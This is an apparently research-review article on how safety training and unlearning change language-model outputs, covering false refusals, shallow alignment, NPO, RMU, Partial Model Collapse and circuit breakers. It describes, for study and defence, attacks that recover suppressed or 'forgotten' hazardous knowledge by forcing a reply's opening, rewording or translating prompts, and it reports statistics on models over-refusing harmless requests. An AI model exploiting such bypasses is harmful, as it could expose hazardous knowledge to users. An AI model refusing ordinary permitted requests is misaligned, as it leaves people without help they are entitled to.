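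Measuring the requests and replies together hides much of this repetition. In the Tülu safety data, including the requests raises the share of distinct two-token sequences from 10.3% to 21.8%, slightly above the share in the ordinary replies alone. A developer who checked whole conversations could conclude that the data was varied enough.

"I'm sorry" appeared 5,062 times in the Tülu safety replies, while "such as" after a comma, one of the most common phrases in the ordinary replies, appeared only 679 times there. But if the counts cover the full datasets, at most about one safety reply in twenty contains "I'm sorry", so the repetition comes from a set of stock phrases rather than one repeated sentence.

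### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

A model can learn to give the standard reply to harmless requests too. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct "How can I smash my exam next week?", it declined to help. Researchers call this a false refusal, and the benchmark XSTest measures it with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 examples each, varying the share of safety data. The false refusal rate on XSTest was 63% with no safety data, 74% with a 10% share and 84% with a 40% share. It fell to 81% at a 70% share, then rose to 97% when all the examples were safety data.

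The figure was already 63% without any safety examples, so at a 40% share they account for at most 21 percentage points. Each safety example also replaced an ordinary one, so the model trained on fewer examples of helpful answers. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not its wording, so it can't separate the effect of repetitive refusals from the effect of more refusals. Repetition is a plausible cause, but a direct test would hold the number of refusals fixed and vary their wording.

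The researchers also recorded each model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at the last token of each prompt. They found the main directions in which it varied and compared one of them with its counterpart in the model trained without safety data. The similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.85 when safety data made up 40% of the data, and to 0.75 when it made up all of it. False refusals rose over the same range, but this correlation doesn't establish that one change caused the other.

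Their remedy adds a term to the loss that depends on how much of the variation in the middle layers lies along a few main directions. The model's XSTest score, where higher means fewer false refusals, rose from 0.51 to 0.86. Scores on four safety benchmarks also rose, while general knowledge and maths scores barely changed. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the XSTest score rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

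The reason the remedy works is less clear. The paper's summary describes the term as a penalty on concentrated variation, but the published formula is the negative of the concentrated share, so minimising it rewards concentration. The improvement shows that developers can reduce false refusals without rewriting the data, but it only weakly supports the explanation that concentrated variation causes those refusals.

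### Where in the reply the change lies

Standard refusals also start with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 7B. Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The base models of Llama-2 and Gemma had no safety training, but they rarely gave harmful replies when the reply was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Supplying this opening cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training therefore mainly had to teach the models to start a refusal, because they could already finish one.

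To find out whether real training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of each chat model with those of its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They called this shallow safety alignment. In their extreme case, a harmful answer $h$ has the probability

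$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_2, \dots, h_m \mid x, h_1)$$

and training pushes the first factor to nearly 0 while leaving the second at 1. The product is close to 0, so the answer vanishes from ordinary samples, but everything after its first token is as likely as it ever was. A failure of this kind is suppressed, not removed.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to cases missing from training. People don't naturally write examples that begin to comply and then refuse, and reinforcement learning can't penalise what follows an opening that the model almost never samples. Some later methods supply these cases with training that starts from partly misaligned replies.

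A second explanation applies even when the training data contains whole refusals. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict most of the rest. Training raises the raw score of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. For example, if the base model gave a refusal's first token a probability of 0.02 and a later token 0.95, training would raise the first token's score about twenty times as much as the later one's (0.98 versus 0.05).

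Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes token probabilities near 1, but real refusals are less predictable. Across 256 harmful instructions, they found that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B grew rapidly more confident after the first few tokens, but the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, training still pushes on each later token with about half the maximum strength, and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens. Much of that push may only teach the model which of several equivalent wordings to use, which would fit the small changes Qi and colleagues saw late in the reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive corrections from several parts of the loss.

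Work on newer models qualifies the finding. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding how to reply. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The change now extends beyond the first few words, but it still occurs mostly before the reply.

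*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages has a larger effect than standard DPO beyond the opening of an unsafe reply. The paper calls any reduction in unsafe tokens "suppression". By its measure, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 9.0 after staged training and 3.3 after standard DPO, across three models. How shallow the change is therefore depends on the training method, and even standard DPO had some effect well past the opening.

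The models' internal states also carry information about harm far into a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted a marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the internal state there. Harmful replies became easier to tell from harmless ones at this marker as the replies grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the reply. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. A model can represent a reply as harmful without that representation stopping the reply. Still, the result means that "a few tokens deep" describes the change in outputs better than it describes what the model represents.

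### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or adds a thin layer over it, which they called a wrapper. In one experiment they trained a small network to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. If its earlier training had rarely included counting *b*, the network learned, roughly, to count *a* and add one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small adjustments at each step), the researchers could restore much of the original ability by deleting just 5 to 15 neurons. Higher learning rates changed more of the underlying computation.

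They then tried something closer to safety training. They trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then trained them further to discourage the twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again, alongside a reference model that had never seen one. The table shows the discouraged model that started at the same level as the reference model and had the same learning rate as the other runs in its group.

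| Stories with a twist, by steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop writing twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The faster return suggests that the ability had survived. The percentages are rough, though. Nearly all match multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on as few as 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

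Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern after preference training. They identified neurons in GPT-2 medium that push the output towards insults and swear words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights, including those of the toxic neurons, hardly changed. Small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the states that activate those neurons. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the neurons easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458. They concluded that training had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it.

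This account is incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They set the toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. For Llama, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while adjusting only the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it to 0.488. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the network, including stronger activity in neurons that push the output away from toxic language.

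Yang and colleagues therefore disagree with Lee and colleagues about how the reduction works, but their results don't suggest that training removed the capability, because the directions in which individual neurons push the output again barely changed. Neither study concerns refusals, and both used models far smaller than today's leading ones. They therefore support a general expectation about light fine-tuning but can't show what happened in any particular chat model.

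### What identical refusals are evidence for

A model that always gives the same refusal often does have the knowledge to answer, but the sameness of its refusals is weak evidence of this. Suppose one developer trains a model on a general corpus, and another trains a model on the same corpus with every text about a certain toxin removed. Both then fine-tune their models on the same refusals. Both models give the same standard reply when asked how to make the toxin, though only the first has that knowledge. If the refusals are equally likely from either model, seeing them shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which model they are dealing with.

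The better argument for suppression is that the model probably learned something about the subject if its original corpus covered it, and refusal training doesn't directly reward forgetting. The experiments by Jain, Lee and their colleagues make it sensible to assume by default that the knowledge survives, particularly after short training with small updates. False refusals are the clearest everyday example. A model that won't help someone "smash" an exam can almost certainly still draw up a revision plan, and the version trained with Liu and colleagues' extra term answered the same question with study advice.

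Surviving knowledge is a failure only if the developer claimed to have removed it. A refusal policy is meant to leave knowledge in place. A model that declines to explain how to make a toxic gas should still be able to tell a parent which cleaning products not to mix, and recognising dangerous requests requires some knowledge of them. Lee and colleagues note that DPO's KL penalty also favours keeping the original behaviour. Consistent refusals across many phrasings are good evidence for a developer's claim that the model declines certain requests, but they are not evidence that the knowledge was removed. Nor is a fixed "I don't know" that an unlearning method has trained the model to give.

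### Low entropy as learned safety

Some researchers treat the narrowness of refusals as a strength. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected four open chat models' replies to 1,000 attempts to get harmful answers, and compared token entropy in the safe and harmful replies. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.477 in safe replies and 1.161 in harmful ones, a gap of 0.684. The smallest gap, for Qwen2.5-7B, was 0.365. They argue that safety training repeats a small set of refusal templates until the model produces them with confidence, while a harmful reply departs from these practised patterns.

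Harmful and safe replies overlap considerably in entropy. If entropy followed a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a randomly chosen harmful reply would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen safe one about 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the model.

Shen and colleagues used this gap as a training signal. The model samples several replies to each of 15,000 unlabelled prompts, and training raises the probability of replies whose entropy is below the group's average, with the usual KL penalty. Nobody marks any reply as safe or unsafe. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted, averaged over 20 attack methods, rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered it to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%, so the improvement depended on rewarding low entropy.

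The researchers see low entropy as a sign of something the model has learned, and they think developers should reinforce it because safety depends on what the model already knows about harm. This view is compatible with the training only suppressing harmful replies. The researchers could measure the gap only because the models had produced harmful replies, so those models could still produce them when the researchers tried the training. The reward also doesn't measure safety. It works because the models' most confident replies were already mostly refusals, and a model that confidently complied with harmful requests would presumably learn to comply more often.

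Shen and colleagues go further and argue that the gap shows that safety is more than a superficial layer. Lyu and colleagues' measurements weaken that argument, because base models with no safety training also make confident predictions once they are a few tokens into a refusal. Safety training may therefore contribute little to the low entropy later in the reply.

The method can also make a model too cautious. With a very weak KL penalty, resistance to attacks reached 99.7%, but scores fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding benchmark. As training continued, the models began to refuse some harmless questions, much as Liu and colleagues saw when they increased the share of safety data.

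## How unlearning methods change answers about forgotten material

A developer who wants a model to forget something has to decide what it should answer instead. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual goal as matching the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set. Developers rarely have that retrained model, so the main methods use objectives that are easier to specify. They train the model either away from the true answer, towards a fixed reply, or towards a meaningless internal state.

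### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set $F$, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the true answer to $x$. The logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum and training has no natural end.

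The effect is easiest to follow for a single token. Let $a$ be the true token, $p_v$ the probability of any token $v$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If training could adjust the raw scores $z$ directly, one step would change them as follows:

$$z_a \to z_a - \eta\,(1-p_a), \qquad z_v \to z_v + \eta\,p_v \quad (v \neq a)$$

Unlearning by gradient ascent pushes down the probability of each token in the forgotten text. The push grows as the model forgets and stays at full strength even when the token's probability is close to zero, whereas in refusal training it fades as the model learns the token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from the original in proportion to the number of steps. In a language model, they saw what they call catastrophic collapse: performance on other tasks soon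 fell to zero and the replies turned to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varies from case to case. In one of their runs, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then got rapidly worse.

The other half of the update determines where the lost probability goes. It raises each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. In a toy example, the exact answer has almost no probability left, and the rest is split 80 to 20 between a paraphrase of it and a wrong answer. Three more steps at a learning rate of 1 change the split to 97 to 3. Gradient ascent can therefore narrow the distribution around a paraphrase of the answer it was meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* calls this the squeezing effect. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the same point about synonyms,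 which can absorb the lost probability and leave the distribution as peaked as before.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss, treated each forget-set answer as the reply that raters disliked, and dropped the preferred reply. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the original, this gives

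$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + \big(\pi_0(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For example, if every token of a 20-token answer becomes three times less likely, the whole answer becomes about 3.5 billion times less likely, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the weight falls to 0.2. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent again. In the same simple classifier, the distance from the original model now grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the weight slows the drift but never stops it.

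Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. When they tried to remove 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors produced output that a statistical test could not distinguish from that of a model retrained without the removed ones. This result does not prove that the outputs were equivalent. The NPO model gave fluent, wrong answers in the original sentence patterns, much as a model that had never seen the removed authors might.

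The squeezing effect still occurs under NPO, however. In one example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a model originally answered that a fictional author writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. The ROUGE-L score of the model's reply, which measures how much of the original wording it shares, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the new reply was "She mainly writes in English." The model still gave the information it was supposed to forget in its most likely reply, and only the wording had changed, so the failure was neither removed nor suppressed. A language model acting as judge generally rated NPO's replies closer in meaning to the original answers than a retrained model's replies were.

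The paper's remedy is to sample the model's own confident replies and unlearn those as well. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, this scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for the retrained model. The remedy also did well on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 54%, compared with a fall to 44% under NPO.

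### Fixed replies and scrambled states

In "I don't know" training, developers choose which answer gains the probability that the true answer loses. They replace each true answer in the forget set with a stock admission of ignorance and fine-tune the model to produce it. The loss is the same as in refusal training and has no term for the true answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to claim ignorance on common-sense questions.

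Representation misdirection (usually called RMU) changes the model's internal activations and doesn't specify a reply. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, developers pick one layer of the network and draw a random direction. They then train the model so that its activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed point in that direction. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless input whichever forgotten topic the user asks about, and they produce the reply from that input.

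*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant of RMU that scales the target to the size of the original activation, and another that adds random noise to the original activation instead of replacing it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction associated with truthful answers as the target, rather than a random one, and the models became more truthful on TruthfulQA while still unlearning the hazardous material. RMU narrows the network's internal states, so many different inputs end up in nearly the same state. The replies may still vary, so a diversity score computed on them could miss this narrowing.

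### Broken replies that count as forgetting

After gradient ascent, one model gave the reply "always always always", which scored a perfect 0.00 on all three of TOFU's forgetting measures. An evaluator should be suspicious of a zero for shared wording, because a model that never learned a fact usually still repeats the wording of the question in its answer. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a retrained model was asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, and it gave the wrong name in a sentence otherwise almost identical to the correct one. A reply that shares no wording with the correct answer is therefore more likely to be broken output or a refusal than a sign of real ignorance.

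The brake in NPO doesn't reliably prevent this. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that came second of 26 in an unlearning competition, in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*. They used NPO with two retain-set terms to train one model that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged their weights. In their own tests, the merged model scored 0.939 on the forget and retain tasks together. An attack designed to detect whether a text was in the training data did no better than chance.

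The same model answered "6 6 6" and kept repeating the digit when asked for a fictional person's email address, and did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell to 0.35, from the original model's 0.88, although Xu and colleagues describe its MMLU score as comparable. Part of the forget set consisted of personal details full of digits, and they think repeating digits was an easy way for the model to lower the loss. They also blame the forgetting term, which pushes the model away from answers without showing it better ones. They modelled the 50 questions on patterns in the forget set, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for general knowledge as a whole.

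Multiple-choice scores can also hide a broken model. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model unlearned with NPO on the WMDP biology questions, and its accuracy stayed at 26%, close to chance, under every decoding setting. When they added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options and let it write freely, it produced gibberish. An evaluator who saw only the 26% score could not have told whether the model lacked the knowledge, had learned to refuse or was broken.

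### Knowledge lost around the forget set

Some of the damage from unlearning appears only when someone searches for it. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They wrote one set of questions around keywords from the forget set. For a second set, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model answered with gibberish. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the unlearned models got the lowest grade, alongside MMLU accuracy before and after unlearning.

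| Method | Keyword questions | Searched-for questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched replies | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained text | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain-set training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The original models got the lowest grade on none of the keyword questions and on at most 1% of the others. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already drawn the worst possible answers during the search, so the 98.7% shows that such questions exist but gives little indication of how often a user would meet one. The keyword questions are more informative because nobody selected them for failure. One of the questions that the RMU model could not answer coherently was how virology relates to other sciences, even though the model's MMLU score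 had barely changed.

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the first model in the table by fine-tuning it on the harmless questions they had found. When they trained it to match the original model's outputs on those questions, the share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 90%. Training it on written answers instead raised the share to 10%. They had filtered out questions that overlapped with the harmful material, so the repair is unlikely to have retaught the model those harmful answers. More likely, unlearning had suppressed them. Adding the questions to the retain set and unlearning again kept harmful answers at zero, but each new model failed on other harmless questions.

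### Lowering entropy on purpose

Scholten and colleagues aimed to make replies about forgotten material less diverse because they had found a flaw in earlier tests, most of which relied on greedy decoding. They examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy replies suggested that the knowledge was gone, but some sampled replies gave correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a leak was above 10%.

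They calculate that bound from the number of leaks, $S$, in $n$ sampled replies to one question. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the chance that the next reply leaks is at most the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$. If no reply leaks, the bound is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, which is about 0.3% for 1,024 replies at 95% confidence. When a leak is a matter of degree, such as how much of a passage the model repeats, they use a looser bound that adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to the observed share of bad replies. For the same sample size and confidence, the added term is 3.8 percentage points.

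A high upper bound can come from a small sample as well as a leaky model, so the true leak rates behind the 38% may be lower. The guarantee also covers only the exact prompt the evaluator tested. The central finding is still hard to dispute, because the sampled replies contained correct answers that greedy decoding missed. Scholten and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave three models harmful requests, with sampled replies more toxic on average than greedy ones.

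Their remedy lowers average token entropy, $H$, on the forget set and slightly raises it on the retain set, $R$, by adding two terms to an existing unlearning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{F}[H] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[H], \qquad \lambda_f > 0,\ \lambda_r < 0$$

The method also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in a reply passes a threshold. In tests on TOFU with a small model, a stronger penalty reduced the diversity of answers to forget-set questions to nearly zero, while replies on other subjects could stay at least as varied as under plain NPO.

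The entropy term doesn't depend on what the reply contains, so a model that names the secret in 60% of its replies could reach zero entropy by naming it every time. The method therefore relies on the unlearning loss to have already made a safe reply the most likely one, but because of the squeezing effect, the most likely reply may be a paraphrase of the secret. This could help explain why the penalty led to slightly more leakage than plain NPO in tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, who object to reducing diversity in the first place.

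### Raising entropy instead

Other researchers push entropy in the opposite direction. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) adopts the principle that a model which has forgotten a fact should be less certain at the tokens that carry it than a model which has memorised it. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) trains the raw scores on forget-set text to be equal, which makes every token equally likely. *BLADE* (2026) raises entropy only up to a set level, using the loss

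$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

for a text of $N$ tokens, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Once a token is uncertain enough, its term becomes zero and training leaves it alone. With $\tau$ at 0.5 and 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, "enough" means as uncertain as an even choice among about 358 tokens.

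A model made completely uncertain does not behave like one that never learned the fact. In the invented example of Ilse Marrant, the model that never learned her birthplace guessed among six Belgian towns, whereas a model that gave every token equal probability would produce mostly fragments of words. *What Should LLMs Forget* reduces this problem by raising entropy only at the tokens that carry the knowledge, so the rest of the sentence can stay intact. *Maximizing Local Entropy* evens out the probabilities of only the most likely candidates at each step. With ten candidates, the true token would still appear in about a tenth of samples, but its frequency would not distinguish it from the other nine.

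When an entropy penalty succeeds, the model's answers to forget-set questions show almost no diversity, whereas after a successful run of *BLADE* they are very diverse. From diversity alone, an evaluator comparing the two models could tell which method the developer had used, but not which model had forgotten more.

### Partial Model Collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety that can occur when developers train a model repeatedly on its own output. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, try to cause it deliberately, but only for the questions a model should forget. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, repeats four steps:

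1. Sample $n$ replies to a forget-set question from the current model.
2. Give each reply a reward $r$ and pick one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours high rewards.
3. Fine-tune the model on the chosen reply, and on correct answers to retain-set questions.
4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

In the experiments, the reward was 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answer and the original model's greedy answer. The method needs no list of true answers, which is useful when privacy rules prevent a developer from keeping one. It still uses the information to be forgotten indirectly, since the original model's greedy answer will often be the true one.

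The convergence theorem concerns the reward. Let $r^*$ be the highest possible reward and $p_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds. If the original model gives some probability to replies with reward $r^*$, then for every forget-set question

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] \to e^{r^*}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] \to 0$$

To see why, consider a simplified case in which each reply either repeats the original answer or avoids it, and the selection always picks a reply that avoids it if there is one. The original answer then survives a round only if all $n$ samples repeat it, so a probability of $q$ becomes $q^n$. If the model initially avoids the answer 5% of the time and $n$ is 5, it does so 23% of the time after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. If it never avoids the answer, no round changes anything, which is why the theorem needs its assumption. The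 researchers say they have not met this obstacle in practice.

The theorem also assumes no errors from finite samples or from the network's limits. Finite-sample errors cause ordinary model collapse, so the theorem's result comes from selection by reward instead. The result limits variation in the reward but not in the replies, since any number of different replies can share the top reward. It also does not cover reworded questions or what remains in the weights.

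The trained models' replies fell into three groups: invented facts, gibberish, and statements that the information was not available. The last group was not rewarded directly, but the reward favours it indirectly because plausible wrong answers tend to reuse the wording of the right one and score lower for the overlap. The method therefore discourages plausible wrong answers, which retrained models often give. The researchers acknowledge that they did not reward coherence, and suggest that later versions could penalise gibberish and invention.

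On TOFU, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, Partial Model Collapse gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability than gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training. NPO lowered the probability of forget-set tokens in Wikipedia passages by 0.12 on average, even where they had nothing to do with the forgotten authors, while Partial Model Collapse left the average roughly unchanged. In a related test, NPO could make the true answer so unlikely that its low probability was a clue to which answer was true.

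Partial Model Collapse and "I don't know" training both leaked little when the researchers drew 100 ordinary replies per question. But when they forced each reply to begin with "The answer is:", the model trained to say "I don't know" revealed much of what it had supposedly forgotten. Its training had mainly changed how replies began, as in shallow safety alignment, and the forced opening bypassed that change. Partial Model Collapse leaked less in this test. The researchers attribute this to its use of fresh samples in every round, which expose the model to many ways of answering instead of one fixed sequence.

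This is good evidence that the method's effect extends further into the reply than a stock phrase does, but it comes from a test with one forced opening. The researchers left resistance to relearning and to adversarial attacks for future work, so they have not shown whether the knowledge is gone from the weights. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the method, it leaked far less than most other methods but did worse on the retain set. Their own method, RULE, did better on both measures. In each round, RULE samples the current model's replies, finds the most revealing ones and adds them to the forget set.

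### Methods that resisted re-prompting

Unlearning methods differ a good deal in how well they withstand reworded questions. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on hazardous biology questions that were rewritten as poems or conversations, translated, or placed after irrelevant text. RMU and two other methods resisted these changes and kept most of the models' general ability. Four more also resisted but made their models worse at unrelated questions, so some of the resistance may have come from general damage. The eighth seemed to work, but its model recovered much of the knowledge when filler text in Hindi was added.

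In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on three models and concluded that unlearning tends either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage general ability. They could often recover an answer just by telling the model which words in the question to focus on. They attributed the damage to training that penalises every token in the forget set equally, including common words that the model also needs for other text.

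The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. RMU was also the hardest method to undo in Zhang and colleagues' tests on news and books, and Jang and colleagues could not read the answers from its internal activations either. But RMU's models often failed to answer in the required format, and when Ko and colleagues searched for gibberish, RMU had the highest failure rate. RMU's models may therefore resist re-prompting partly because they are broken on the topics concerned.

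## What adversarial defences do to outputs under attack

Unlearned models sometimes resist reworded prompts because their replies on the forgotten topics have become incoherent. Some adversarial defences cause that incoherence on purpose, while others make the model refuse more kinds of prompt. Researchers usually compare these defences by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that still draw a harmful reply after an attack alters the prompt. A judge, usually another language model, decides which replies are harmful. The rate does not show whether the remaining replies are refusals, gibberish or fluent wrong answers.

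### Training on attacks already found

Adversarial training searches for prompts that defeat the current model, then trains the model to give the desired reply to them. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ the desired reply (usually a refusal), $\delta$ a change to the prompt and $\Delta$ the set of changes an attacker may make. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta)\Big]$$

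where $L$ is the loss for predicting $y$. Nobody can check every possible prompt, so a search stands in for the maximum, and training covers only the attacks that the search finds. In this simple form the loss counts only the desired reply, so, like refusal training, it doesn't reward the model for losing the knowledge behind a harmful answer.

Adversarial training often protects a model much better against the attack used in training than against others. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested R2D2, an earlier Mistral model adversarially trained against one automated attack. That attack succeeded on 7.8% of requests, but another succeeded on 68.7%.

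Adversarial training pairs more prompts with the same kind of reply, so one would expect replies to harmful requests to become more alike. Very few published studies appear to measure the defended model's replies before and after such training. Recent work has mostly measured the variety of the attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which alters the model's internal activations during training instead of its prompts, reports semantic entropy for the adversarial behaviours it trains on. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average embedding distance between attacks aimed at the same behaviour fell from about 0.23 to 0.14 in each of three runs. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender during training delayed the narrowing, but the difference had disappeared by the 24th round.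 In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains attacker and defender in alternation, the attacker scored 0.588 for diversity, compared with 0.156 without the alternation.

These figures can't show whether the defended models' replies narrowed, but they matter for interpreting a defence's results. A model that has learned to refuse a repetitive attacker will score well against that attacker, even though it may never have been exposed to other kinds of attack.

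### Disrupting the states behind a harmful reply

Zou and colleagues' own method, called circuit breakers, works on the network's internal states. It uses a set of harmful replies and a set of ordinary conversations. Let $h_0$ be the original model's internal state at a chosen layer, $h_\theta$ the state of the model in training, $x_s$ a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one. The loss is

$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s), h_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\rVert$$

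The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model away from the states that used to accompany harmful replies, and the second holds its states on ordinary text in place. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls by half while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same final value. The method is related to RMU but has no fixed target direction. It also does not specify a reply, so the model may refuse or produce incoherent text.

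Because the loss targets the harmful reply, the defence should work whichever prompt produced it. Averaged over ten test conditions, one of them with no attack, the rate of harmful replies fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful reply succeeded on 4.9% of requests to the Mistral model with circuit breakers, compared with 46.9% for the adversarially trained one. Coverage still depends on the training data, since models trained on one category of harm generally resisted dissimilar categories less well than similar ones.

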